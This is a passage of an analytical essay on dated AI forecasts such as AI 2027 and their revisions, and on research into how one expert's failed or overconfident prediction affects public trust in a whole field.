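The dated forecast that has drawn the most attention is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), published on 3 April 2025. It describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. One of its two endings contains the mass killing that Pinker described. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

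*AI 2027* opens with the prediction that "the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will be enormous", which has until 2035 to come true. Its authors called the scenario their "best guess" about what that impact might look like. As Pinker acknowledged, 2027 was only their most likely year for AGI (the mode), and their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were later. A forecaster who thinks AGI could come soon but might also take decades will have a median well after the mode.

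Many readers missed the distinction, and the authors are partly to blame. They added a note explaining it to the top of the scenario on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently.

The same post lists every forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the authors, could find in their records. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table adds their later updates.

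| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | *AI 2027* published |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected the forecasting model; Kokotajlo talked to another forecaster |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
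| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model finished |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Coding agents improved faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Little change | New estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

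In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The complaint was fair, but Kokotajlo's median had still moved later by more than two years in nine months.

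AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts for an "automated coder" forward again, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

The latest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They count AI researchers as superhuman roughly when a company would choose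 them working alone over the best human team working without AI. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes. METR was also unsure of its estimate and would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the military news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Someone who saw only the January and November headlines could reasonably conclude that these forecasters don't know what they think. A more charitable reading is that they published their uncertainty and then changed their estimates as evidence came in. Most of Kokotajlo's large revisions have been towards earlier dates, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

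It is too early to call the AI 2027 scenario a failure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The forecasters were roughly right that coding would become largely automated in early 2026 and that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind. They were wrong that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by the middle of the year, and too optimistic about security at the leading American company. They called their forecast of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error.

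The authors chose the measures, did the grading themselves and changed their methods between rounds, so these percentages deserve some caution. But their claim about China was specific enough for outsiders to show that it was wrong.

Kokotajlo had published an earlier forecast, the 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the essay's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he is Kokotajlo's co-author.

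### Predictions that progress would stall

Sceptics have also made predictions that failed. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4, a far more capable model than anything then available, came out twelve months later. Marcus's main complaint, that the models were unreliable and made things up, still applies. Early in 2024 he correctly predicted that the year would bring either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

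Confidence in AI fell again in autumn 2025. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried the new coding agents and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." By then Wiblin had spent weeks preparing a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer. He later called it possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He thinks people were misled because nobody had solved any of the problems that were supposed to be holding agents back, such as learning continuously from experience. Instead, the companies had trained the models harder, and errors became rare enough for people to hand over whole projects.

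Wiblin also points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI results on 40 tests. It rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, and it has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024. He says "people kept predicting AI was about to hit a wall," but it never did.

Sceptics who said in 2022 that AI models would stop improving were wrong, but those who said ordinary jobs would be harder to automate than test questions were largely right. By the summer of 2026 the best models often completed programming tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. These results are hard to reconcile with claims that the technology had stalled in 2022 or 2025. But the programming tasks are neatly specified, and among tasks of a length that models complete half the time, there are typically about a third that they never complete. AI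 systems that researchers put in charge of a real shop and café have struggled with staff, suppliers and paperwork.

Some sceptical claims are true but don't support the conclusions people draw from them. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper published in December 2025, argued that no leading model had ever invented a new kind of AI architecture by itself, and gave this as a reason to doubt that AI would soon improve itself. METR's estimate eleven months later suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal without inventing a new architecture. It can write code and run experiments for people who already have ideas.

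### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Pundits choose which predictions to make and which to mention afterwards. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked many people the same questions and recorded their answers. Some participants were specialists in AI or other threats, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events.

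Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school pupils. Specialists gave an 8.6% chance. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores.

A single miss like this doesn't prove that anybody was badly calibrated, but the superforecasters also gave low odds to the scores that models had reached by mid-2025 on three standard tests. They gave 9.3% for mathematics, 7.2% for general knowledge and 20.1% for reading long texts. The specialists did better on all three, though they too expected slower progress. These four errors are not really independent, because someone who underestimates the general speed of AI will make all four.

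Safety-minded forecasters made the same mistake. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on two of those tests. He then moved his median for transformative AI from 2060 to 2050, still far later than any date he gives now.

In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The Olympiad result gives a weak reason to distrust the lower figure. It shows that the superforecasters expected AI to advance more slowly than it has, but an AI that is good at mathematics need not be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine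 months earlier.

### Why extinction forecasts are hard to score

The Olympiad question had a deadline and a clear answer, but most forecasts of extinction have a deadline decades away or none at all. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years off, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. When a deadline passes safely, how much people should learn from it depends on the probability the forecaster gave.

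Suppose one forecaster says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by a certain date, and a rival says there is no chance. Someone who can't choose between them gives each a 50% chance of being right. The date then passes without a catastrophe, an outcome to which the forecaster gave a 90% chance and the rival 100%. That person should now lower the forecaster's chance of being right from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 47%.

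If the forecaster had said 95%, they would have given the quiet outcome only a 5% chance, and belief in them would fall to 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%. For any stated probability *p*, belief falls from 50% to (1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − *p*).

| Stated chance of catastrophe by the deadline | Belief in the forecaster after it passes safely |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

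If people are still here in 2036, that alone will be very little evidence that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was wrong. Critics who treat every year without a catastrophe as a refutation overstate the evidence. But repeated predictions can be tested more strongly. Suppose a forecaster predicts a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, and a reader thinks the forecaster is as likely to be right as a rival who puts the risk near zero. After ten years without a catastrophe, the reader's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to about 26%.

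Predictions of human extinction can only be seen to fail, because nobody would be left to see one come true. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore look a little worse to the public after each deadline passes, and a reckless one will look much worse.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for AI catastrophe is built so that no evidence can count against it. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer, but the problem they describe is real. If believers dismiss a model's good behavior because they expect only a superintelligent model to turn on people, nothing observed before the catastrophe could change their minds. Forecasters can respond by predicting earlier developments, as *AI 2027* did for coding and China. Such predictions test a forecaster's account of how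 AI will develop, but they are a much weaker test of the last step, from very capable AI to human extinction.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that banks, power grids and air traffic systems might break down at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent, by most estimates, about $300 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated the danger.

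The fault was real. Engineers had found it by setting clocks forward and watching programs fail. Some systems they missed did go wrong, including one in Sheffield, England, that sent incorrect Down's syndrome screening results to more than 150 pregnant women. It is less clear how much of the spending was necessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and came through almost as well. Defenders of the repair work reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed for everyone. Both arguments are plausible, and a quiet New Year's Day is consistent with either.

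AI safety experts can use this defence only if somebody took the precaution and there is independent evidence of the danger, such as the failed tests of the 1990s. GPT-2 doesn't qualify, because OpenAI went on to release the full model and the feared wave of misuse did not follow.

The defence may matter more in future. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported. If governments agreed to that, no superhuman AI researcher would appear in 2027, and critics could call the group's forecast false even though the group had got the delay it wanted. Since August the group has therefore said that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, which makes them conditional projections. The condition is sensible, but it also gives the group a possible excuse for a missed date, because after a partial slowdown people could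 argue about whether the slowdown was the reason.

### The fear of crying wolf

In December 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the journalist Garrison Lovely that she worried some safety advocates' very short timelines were setting them up for a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". Lovely introduces the interviews, conducted for *MIT Technology Review*, in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. If AGI did not come in 2027, Toner said, people would say that the forecasters had made fools of themselves and that nobody should listen to them again. She thought this would also hurt people who are very concerned about AI safety but never said anything about short timelines.

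Toner didn't think this reaction would be fair. Someone who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2027, and thought that was high enough to prepare for, has not made a false prediction if it doesn't arrive by then. Audiences may not make that allowance, and some newspapers treated the most likely year in a forecast as a firm prediction.

The AI Futures Project has responded by publishing its changes of mind as they happen. Its April 2026 update opens with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This helps anyone who reads the updates, but far more people will have heard of the year in the title of AI 2027. Marcus, who raised the same fear as Toner, would prefer that people stop saying AGI is near. That would protect the field's reputation if AGI is far away, but if AGI is close, people would go without the warning when they most need it.

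Toner spoke while timelines were getting longer. Since then the dates have bunched together, and several prominent ones fall in the coming year:

- Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%, so people who worry about AI were among those who doubted it.
- Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said in August 2025 that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over", as Matteo Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, reported.
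- Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI systems could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.
- The authors of *AI 2027* expect a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027.

Tegmark and Christiano said what could happen, so an uneventful 2027 would count against them only slightly, and neither gave a percentage that would show how much. *AI 2027* presents its prediction as likely and defines what it predicts. If development continues at full speed and no researcher meeting that definition has appeared by January 2028, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about 2027 twice.

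## How could one expert's mistake lower trust in the whole field?

Helen Toner feared that if AGI did not arrive in 2027, people would stop listening even to safety advocates who had never predicted it would. Social scientists call this a spillover, a change in trust towards people who had no part in the event that caused it. Someone who hears about a failed forecast might decide that the other experts use the same faulty methods. They might be unable to tell one expert from another, or assume that the one who was wrong is typical of the rest.

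### From a failed forecast to shared methods

It can be reasonable to trust a whole field less because of one failed forecast. Keller, the imaginary researcher from earlier, announced that an AI system would certainly disable a national power grid by December. This time the listener is a legislator with no other dealings with the field. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the field's forecasting methods are reliable. She would expect a prominent forecast like Keller's to fail 20% of the time if they are reliable and 50% of the time if they are not.

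December passes without incident, so Keller was wrong. Beforehand, the chance that the methods were reliable and he would be wrong anyway was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance that they were unreliable and he would be wrong was 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Her belief that the methods are reliable should therefore fall from 70% to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.15), or about 48%. This should also lower her trust in everyone else who uses those methods, including people who never mentioned power grids.

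Suppose that several of Keller's colleagues had said publicly in the spring that he was wrong. A forecaster who has broken with his colleagues may well miss even if the field's methods are reliable. The legislator might therefore put the chance of a miss at 40% if the methods are reliable, and leave it at 50% if they are not. The same calculation gives 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.15), so her confidence that the methods are reliable falls only to about 65%.

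| What Keller's colleagues did beforehand | Belief in the methods after a miss | Belief in the methods after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 48% | 79% |
| Disagreed in public | 65% | 74% |

Colleagues who distance themselves from Keller's forecast give up part of the credit if it comes true. But if they think he is wrong, the calculation shows they have good reason to say so early and publicly. Disagreeing after the deadline does much less to protect trust in the field, since people in good and bad fields alike would want to disown a forecaster who had just failed. Private doubts don't help, because the legislator never hears them. Keller's colleagues only need to publish a different forecast, and they can do that without insulting him.

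However, the legislator might take the disagreement itself as a sign that nobody in the field knows what they are doing. If the dispute had already lowered her belief from 70% to less than about 54%, Keller's miss would then take it below 48%, and the field would have done better to keep quiet. These calculations don't show whether audiences react that way.

People can also read too much into a failed forecast, because failures make better stories than successes. Imagine ten forecasters working independently, each as likely to miss as Keller was when his colleagues kept quiet. Even if their methods are reliable, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will miss. If their methods are unreliable, a miss is almost certain. A legislator who hears only that some AI safety expert was wrong should therefore lower her confidence in the methods from 70% to about 68%. If she reacts as though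 she had picked one expert at random and found that he was wrong, her confidence will fall to 48%, and she will trust the other nine less than she should.

### When outsiders can't tell experts apart

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal version 1996), the economist Jean Tirole argued that groups have reputations because outsiders see individual records imperfectly. Outsiders would not need the group's reputation if they knew exactly how each member had behaved, and no member would have a reason to protect it if outsiders knew nothing about any individual. Usually they know a little, so they judge a person partly on that person's record and partly on the group's.

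Tirole's main example is corruption. In his model, clients decide whether to trust suppliers with valuable work. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when they gain from it. The more often a supplier has cheated, the more likely a client is to find out.

Tirole then asked what happens if cheating becomes more profitable for a single period. The suppliers working at the time cheat, and because this damages their records, they have less to lose by cheating again. New suppliers have clean records, but clients can't tell them from old offenders who haven't been caught, so they distrust the newcomers too. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers gain nothing by staying honest and start to cheat, which makes clients suspicious of the next arrivals. As Tirole put it, "the new generations suffer from the original sin of their elders". In the model, a brief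 crackdown on corruption doesn't undo the damage.

In AI safety, the closest parallel to cheating would be exaggeration, since an honest mistake is not a choice to cheat anyone. If readers already assume that everyone in the field exaggerates, a young researcher gets little credit for a careful estimate and may do better with a bold one that attracts attention. Nobody has shown that this is happening. One remedy that follows from the model is to make each forecaster's record easier to look up, so that readers have less need to rely on the reputation of the whole group.

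Tirole points out that a car buyer doesn't know who built the car and relies on the brand, but the manufacturer knows and can fire careless workers. AI safety experts share something like a brand, but the field has no single employer that can identify and fire the careless ones. Outsiders can stop listening to a careless expert only if they know who it was.

### Exceptions and typical members

Psychologists have approached the same problem by studying how people revise stereotypes. Weber and Crocker (1983) compared three accounts of how people respond to group members who don't fit the stereotype. In the bookkeeping account, people adjust their view of the group a little with each new piece of evidence. In the conversion account, one dramatic case changes their view all at once. In the subtyping account, they treat the members who don't fit as exceptions and keep their original view of the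 group.

Weber and Crocker gave participants descriptions of members of a group, such as lawyers. Some participants read about a few members who contradicted the stereotype in many ways. Others read the same amount of contradictory evidence spread across many members. When the evidence was concentrated in a few people, participants mostly treated those people as exceptions. When it was spread out, they mostly adjusted their view of the whole group. Another of the experiments suggested that people make these exceptions because they see dramatically unusual individuals as unrepresentative. Johnston and Hewstone (1992), in *Cognitive models of stereotype change*, tested several possible explanations and found that only one, how typical of the group the unusual members seemed, accounted for changes in the stereotype.

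If trust works the same way, ten modest errors by ten ordinary researchers would harm a field more than ten errors by one notorious colleague. The legislator's calculation supports this, because ten people who make separate mistakes are more likely to share a method than a personal failing. An extreme colleague might make the others look more moderate, which political scientists call a radical flank effect.

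This is little comfort to AI safety experts, for two reasons. First, the participants already had an idea of what lawyers were like, so an odd lawyer stood out. Someone who first hears about AI safety from a man on television predicting the end of the world has no earlier idea of the field, and may base one on him. Second, it is hard to call Yudkowsky an exception when he helped to found the field, however unusual his opinions are within it.

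The other reason is that subtyping, which means treating someone as an exception to their group, lets people keep the opinion of the field they already have. Readers who respect AI safety can dismiss Keller as a crank, but readers who think the field is a doomsday cult can just as easily decide that the careful evaluator who testified last week is the exception.

### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

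In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 American adults the following summer to test how the endorsement affected public trust. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups then rated how well informed and how unbiased they thought *Nature* and US scientists were.

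Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* by 0.85 standard deviations on being well informed and 0.63 on being unbiased. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary, and these are big drops for one short message. Trump supporters' trust in US scientists also fell, by 0.13 on being informed and 0.16 on being unbiased, although the scientists had endorsed nobody. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly or not at all.

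Trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell furthest, which is odd because an endorsement is some evidence of political bias but little evidence of whether a journal understands vaccines. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s fell from 37% to about 23%. Distrust of the journal's politics had spread to its science before it spread to other scientists.

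Zhang found no significant change in whether participants believed that climate change was real and caused by people, or that climate scientists agreed about it. People can evidently think less of scientists without changing their minds about the scientists' claims.

Zhang also asked participants beforehand how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were sure it had. This suggests that the first group lost trust because they learned something new about *Nature*, as the legislator did about Keller, and not only because the message reminded them of politics.

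Zhang measured trust minutes after people had read the message and doesn't know how long the effects lasted. Zhang also cautions that a less prominent journal might not have done the same harm, because people may treat *Nature* as representing science in general. The experiment tested a political endorsement, not a mistake or a dispute between experts. It shows that distrust can spread from one journal to all scientists, but here it spread among people who had just learned that the journal opposed their candidate. *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, an article in The Conversation by other researchers, also reports that journals' endorsements of Biden reduced trust in science, most of all among conservatives.

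### Retracted papers and their neighbours

The best study of how a mistake's effects spread within a field looks at how scientists themselves react. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) examined what happened after journals retracted 1,104 biomedical papers, withdrawing them from the scientific record. They used the subject keywords that librarians assign to papers to find earlier work on the same narrow topics, and left out anything that shared an author with the retracted paper. They then compared citations to these related papers with citations to the papers printed next to them in the same journals.

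The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations. Related papers, whose authors had done nothing wrong, lost about 6%, and the loss was still growing years later. Each field lost 75 citations on average, about as many as one of its better papers would receive. Fewer new papers appeared on the topic, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply.

The effect on neighbouring papers depended greatly on the reason for the retraction. They lost no citations when a publisher had printed an article twice by mistake, or when the authors had quarrelled over who owned the materials. When a retraction invalidated a paper's results, neighbouring papers lost 7.8% of their citations if the cause was deliberate deception, and none on average if it was an honest mistake. A field can lose the same knowledge to a botched experiment as to a faked one, so scientists must have been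 reacting to something besides the lost result.

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that researchers feared that staying close to a topic tainted by fraud would hurt their own reputations. As evidence, they found that scientists in industry, who have less reason to care about academic status, reacted much less than academics did. But fraud may also be a real warning about a topic, for example if honest results were hard to get. In the 2012 version of the paper, they conceded that they could not rule out this explanation, in which scientists were simply learning that a field had weak foundations.

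In at least one case, the reaction to one scientist's fraud went too far. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. *Science* retracted the paper within a year, and investigators later found fraud and embezzlement. South Korea's government cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some scientists elsewhere left the field. In 2007 researchers at Harvard showed that some of the Korean team's lesser claims had been useful.

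If outsiders judge AI safety experts the way biomedical researchers judge one another, an honest forecasting mistake would do little harm to trust in the forecaster's colleagues, but a credible accusation of bad faith would do more. Climate scientists faced such an accusation during Climategate in 2009, when somebody published their private emails. In AI safety, Musk's talk of a "psy op" and the charge that warnings are marketing are also accusations of bad faith, and neither depends on a failed forecast.

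### The replication crisis in psychology

In the 2010s, psychologists repeated many published experiments and often failed to get the same results. In the best-known project, they repeated 100 studies and confirmed between a third and a half of the findings. Psychologists worried that the public would stop trusting them, and several ran experiments to test whether this would happen.

*Public Trust in Psychology in Light of the Replication Crisis* (Wingen, Berkessel and Englich, 2019) reported five studies with 1,451 participants. In some of them, people read that either 39 or 83 of 100 psychology studies had replicated. Those who read the lower figure trusted psychologists much less.

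Wingen and his colleagues then tried to repair the loss of trust. They told some people that psychologists had become more open about their data and methods, others that findings often fail to replicate because they depend on the setting, and others that the replication rate had since recovered. None of the messages significantly restored trust, although the effects might have been too small for studies of this size to detect.

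In a larger experiment in 2018, Anvari and Lakens told some of their 1,129 participants about the replication crisis, which lowered trust in psychology's past research. Wingen, in *Trust in Science*, reports that participants who also heard about the reforms trusted past research no more than those who had heard only about the crisis, and trusted future research less. They may have seen the reforms as things psychologists should have been doing all along. If so, AI forecasters who respond to a wrong forecast by explaining their improved methods may not regain much trust, though none of these experiments tested a failed forecast.

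These experiments are weaker evidence of spillover than they first appear, because participants heard that most of a large batch of studies had failed, not just one psychologist's. That is direct evidence about the field. A 2020 experiment by Hendriks and colleagues looked at a single researcher whose study had failed to replicate. Participants thought that researcher less expert, less honest and less well-meaning than one whose study had replicated. An honest mistake therefore lowered trust in the researcher in every sense that Mayer and colleagues distinguish, but this doesn't show whether it also lowered trust in other psychologists.

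### How far distrust travels

People who make a mistake together don't share the blame equally. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2019 study by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi of how retractions affected citations to each co-author's other work. The most eminent tenth of co-authors lost hardly any citations, while the rest lost a significant number. Tirole's theory would predict this difference, because readers can weigh a famous scientist's long record against one bad paper, and junior scientists don't have such a record.

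| Who lost trust or citations | Event | Loss for the source | Loss for the others | Others' loss as a share of the source's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors' other papers | Retraction | | Almost none for the most eminent tenth, significant for the rest | |
| Other papers in the field | Retraction | 69% of citations | 6% of citations | About a twelfth |
| Scientists at large, on being informed | *Nature*'s endorsement | 0.85 standard deviations | 0.13 | About a seventh |
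| Scientists at large, on being unbiased | *Nature*'s endorsement | 0.63 standard deviations | 0.16 | About a quarter |

A retracted paper lost far more citations than its average neighbour, and *Nature* lost far more trust than scientists in general did. The last column doesn't show that distrust spreads more easily to all of science than to a narrow field, because it compares scientists' citations with Trump supporters' survey answers, and few journals are as well known as *Nature*. Distance in subject did matter within biomedicine, where the loss fell mostly on the papers closest to the retracted one.

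A small loss can matter when it falls on many people. Each retracted paper had about 60 related papers on average, and together these lost several times as many citations as the retracted paper did. Similarly, if Keller loses most of his credibility and each of several hundred colleagues loses a tenth as much, together they lose far more than he does. However, Lab Manager's *How much trust do people have in different types of scientists?* reports that Gligorić and colleagues found that trust varies considerably between scientific fields, so a failed AI forecast is more likely to hurt AI researchers than chemists.

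### How exposed is AI safety?

AI safety resembles the fields where retractions did the most harm. Azoulay and colleagues found that related papers lost 14.4% of their citations in "hot" fields, where many papers had recently appeared, and only 3.4% in other fields. The losses were also concentrated in "crowded" fields, where many papers dealt with nearly the same topic. AI safety has many recent papers, and much of its public argument is about a single question. Azoulay and colleagues did not test whether a field's total size matters, but in a small field each person is a larger part of what outsiders see.

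Few members of the public could name an AI safety researcher, and people who know of only one have nobody to compare that expert with. Jacob Coxon was probably the first AI safety researcher some readers of his thread had ever come across. Legislators' staff and specialist journalists deal with many more researchers, so they are better placed to blame only the researcher who made the mistake. One expert's mistake is therefore likely to lower the general public's trust in the field more than theirs, provided the public hears about it.

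Critics such as Parker Thayer can point to the field's shared funders to argue that its members are all alike. None of the spillover studies measured the effect of sharing a funder. But Azoulay and colleagues found losses for papers that shared no author with the retracted one, so distrust can spread beyond the people responsible for a mistake. Shared funders would matter most if the accusation were about money, because it would then apply to everyone they fund.

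The loss of trust could vary with people's politics. In Zhang's experiment, only Trump supporters lost trust in scientists. Online critics already place AI safety on the "woke left", so a mistake that looks partisan would probably lower trust in the field most among Republicans.

The most legitimate reason for one expert's mistake to lower trust in others is that they share methods, but AI safety researchers share fewer methods than their critics imply. *AI 2027* now relies partly on METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, so if no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, a careful reader will have some reason to look again at that estimate. The reader will have almost no reason to reassess people who study how to see inside a model, because their work doesn't depend on when a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

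AI safety experts also disagree in public before the outcome is known, as Keller's colleagues did in the second version of the example. Redwood Research publicly doubted Anthropic's prediction for early 2027. If the prediction proves wrong, readers who saw Redwood's estimate will have some reason to trust Redwood more. But far more people will have heard the prediction than the objection, and they may see the failed prediction as another thing AI experts got wrong.

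## Do experts lose trust when they sound certain and turn out wrong?

Keller said a power failure was certain, and when it didn't happen, the legislator stopped taking his calls. Most experiments on overconfidence suggest that people would react as she did. But viewers who never heard what happened in December would probably still trust Keller more than a colleague who had sounded unsure.

### Why certainty persuades

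The confidence heuristic is psychologists' term for the habit of believing whoever sounds surest. It is often sensible, because people who know something tend to sound surer than people who are guessing. Pulford, Colman and colleagues tested this in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) by asking pairs to identify a target together for money when only one partner had good information about it. Their first experiment, which used faces, confirmed that knowledge makes people confident and that confidence makes them persuasive.

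An expert's confidence misleads people when it is higher than it should be. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Price and Stone, in which participants compared two advisers who predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. The advisers always agreed on the direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but one stated confidence 15 percentage points higher than the other. Participants preferred the more confident adviser, even though they saw the results. Sah and her colleagues suspect that the exaggeration was too small for anyone to notice, so a mildly overconfident expert may never lose trust because of it.

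Sounding excited is riskier than sounding sure. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, König and Jucks (2019) showed 270 German students a forum post about combining brain scans with AI, either in a neutral version or with added remarks such as "simply groundbreaking". Students rated the enthusiastic author as more manipulative and less knowledgeable. When the author introduced himself as a university scientist, enthusiasm also lowered ratings of his integrity and benevolence. Wennerberg's dislike of Evan Hubinger's cheerful post fits this result, although the students read about a promising technology rather than a possible global catastrophe.

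### When the error comes out

Several of the experiments on exposed errors are about witnesses in court. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which witnesses who made a mistake lost more credibility if they had been confident about it. In an experiment summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants read testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible, although the mistake had nothing to do with the accident. The researchers warned that one error casts doubt on everything else a witness says.

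Three of the same researchers, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, concluded from two later experiments that credibility depends on whether people had good reason to believe what they said. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated one of those experiments online with 108 people and added a new one with 109. Their participants read statements from two witnesses who blamed different drivers for an accident. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was sure. Participants chose which witness to believe, and chose again each time they learned something new.

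In the first experiment, both witnesses had picked the wrong man, whose identical twin turned out to be the real passenger. In the second, they had picked the right man, but security footage showed that he had faced away from them the whole time.

| What participants knew | Share believing the confident witness: wrong man, good evidence | Share believing the confident witness: right man, poor evidence |
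|---|---|---|
| Only the testimony | 63% | 65% |
| Also whether the identification was correct | 22% | 74% |
| Also how good the evidence was | 63% | 49% |

The confident witness lost most of his support when he turned out to be wrong, and regained it once participants saw that the mistake was reasonable. His credibility rating recovered only partly, falling from 4.38 out of 6 to 2.67 after the error and rising to 4.07 after the explanation. The witness who had been right by luck finished at 3.43, a full point below where he started.

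This gives AI forecasters a reason to publish their evidence along with their predictions. People who can see why a forecast looked sensible at the time may forgive an error, and they can also tell a good forecast from a lucky one. Hubinger gave a figure with no reasoning, so readers could judge it only by the outcome. But few forecasters will have an excuse as strong as the identical twin in the experiment. The experimenters also presented the twin as a fact, whereas a forecaster has an obvious interest in excusing an error.

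People seem to lose more trust in an adviser who turns out wrong if they listened because the adviser sounded confident. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) gave participants the same advice from two people, one confident and one not. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but when the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the other one more. Trust also fell further after bad advice when participants had followed an adviser for confidence rather than competence. In the researchers' view, people who sound sure stake their reputation on the claim, and listeners hold them accountable if it is wrong.

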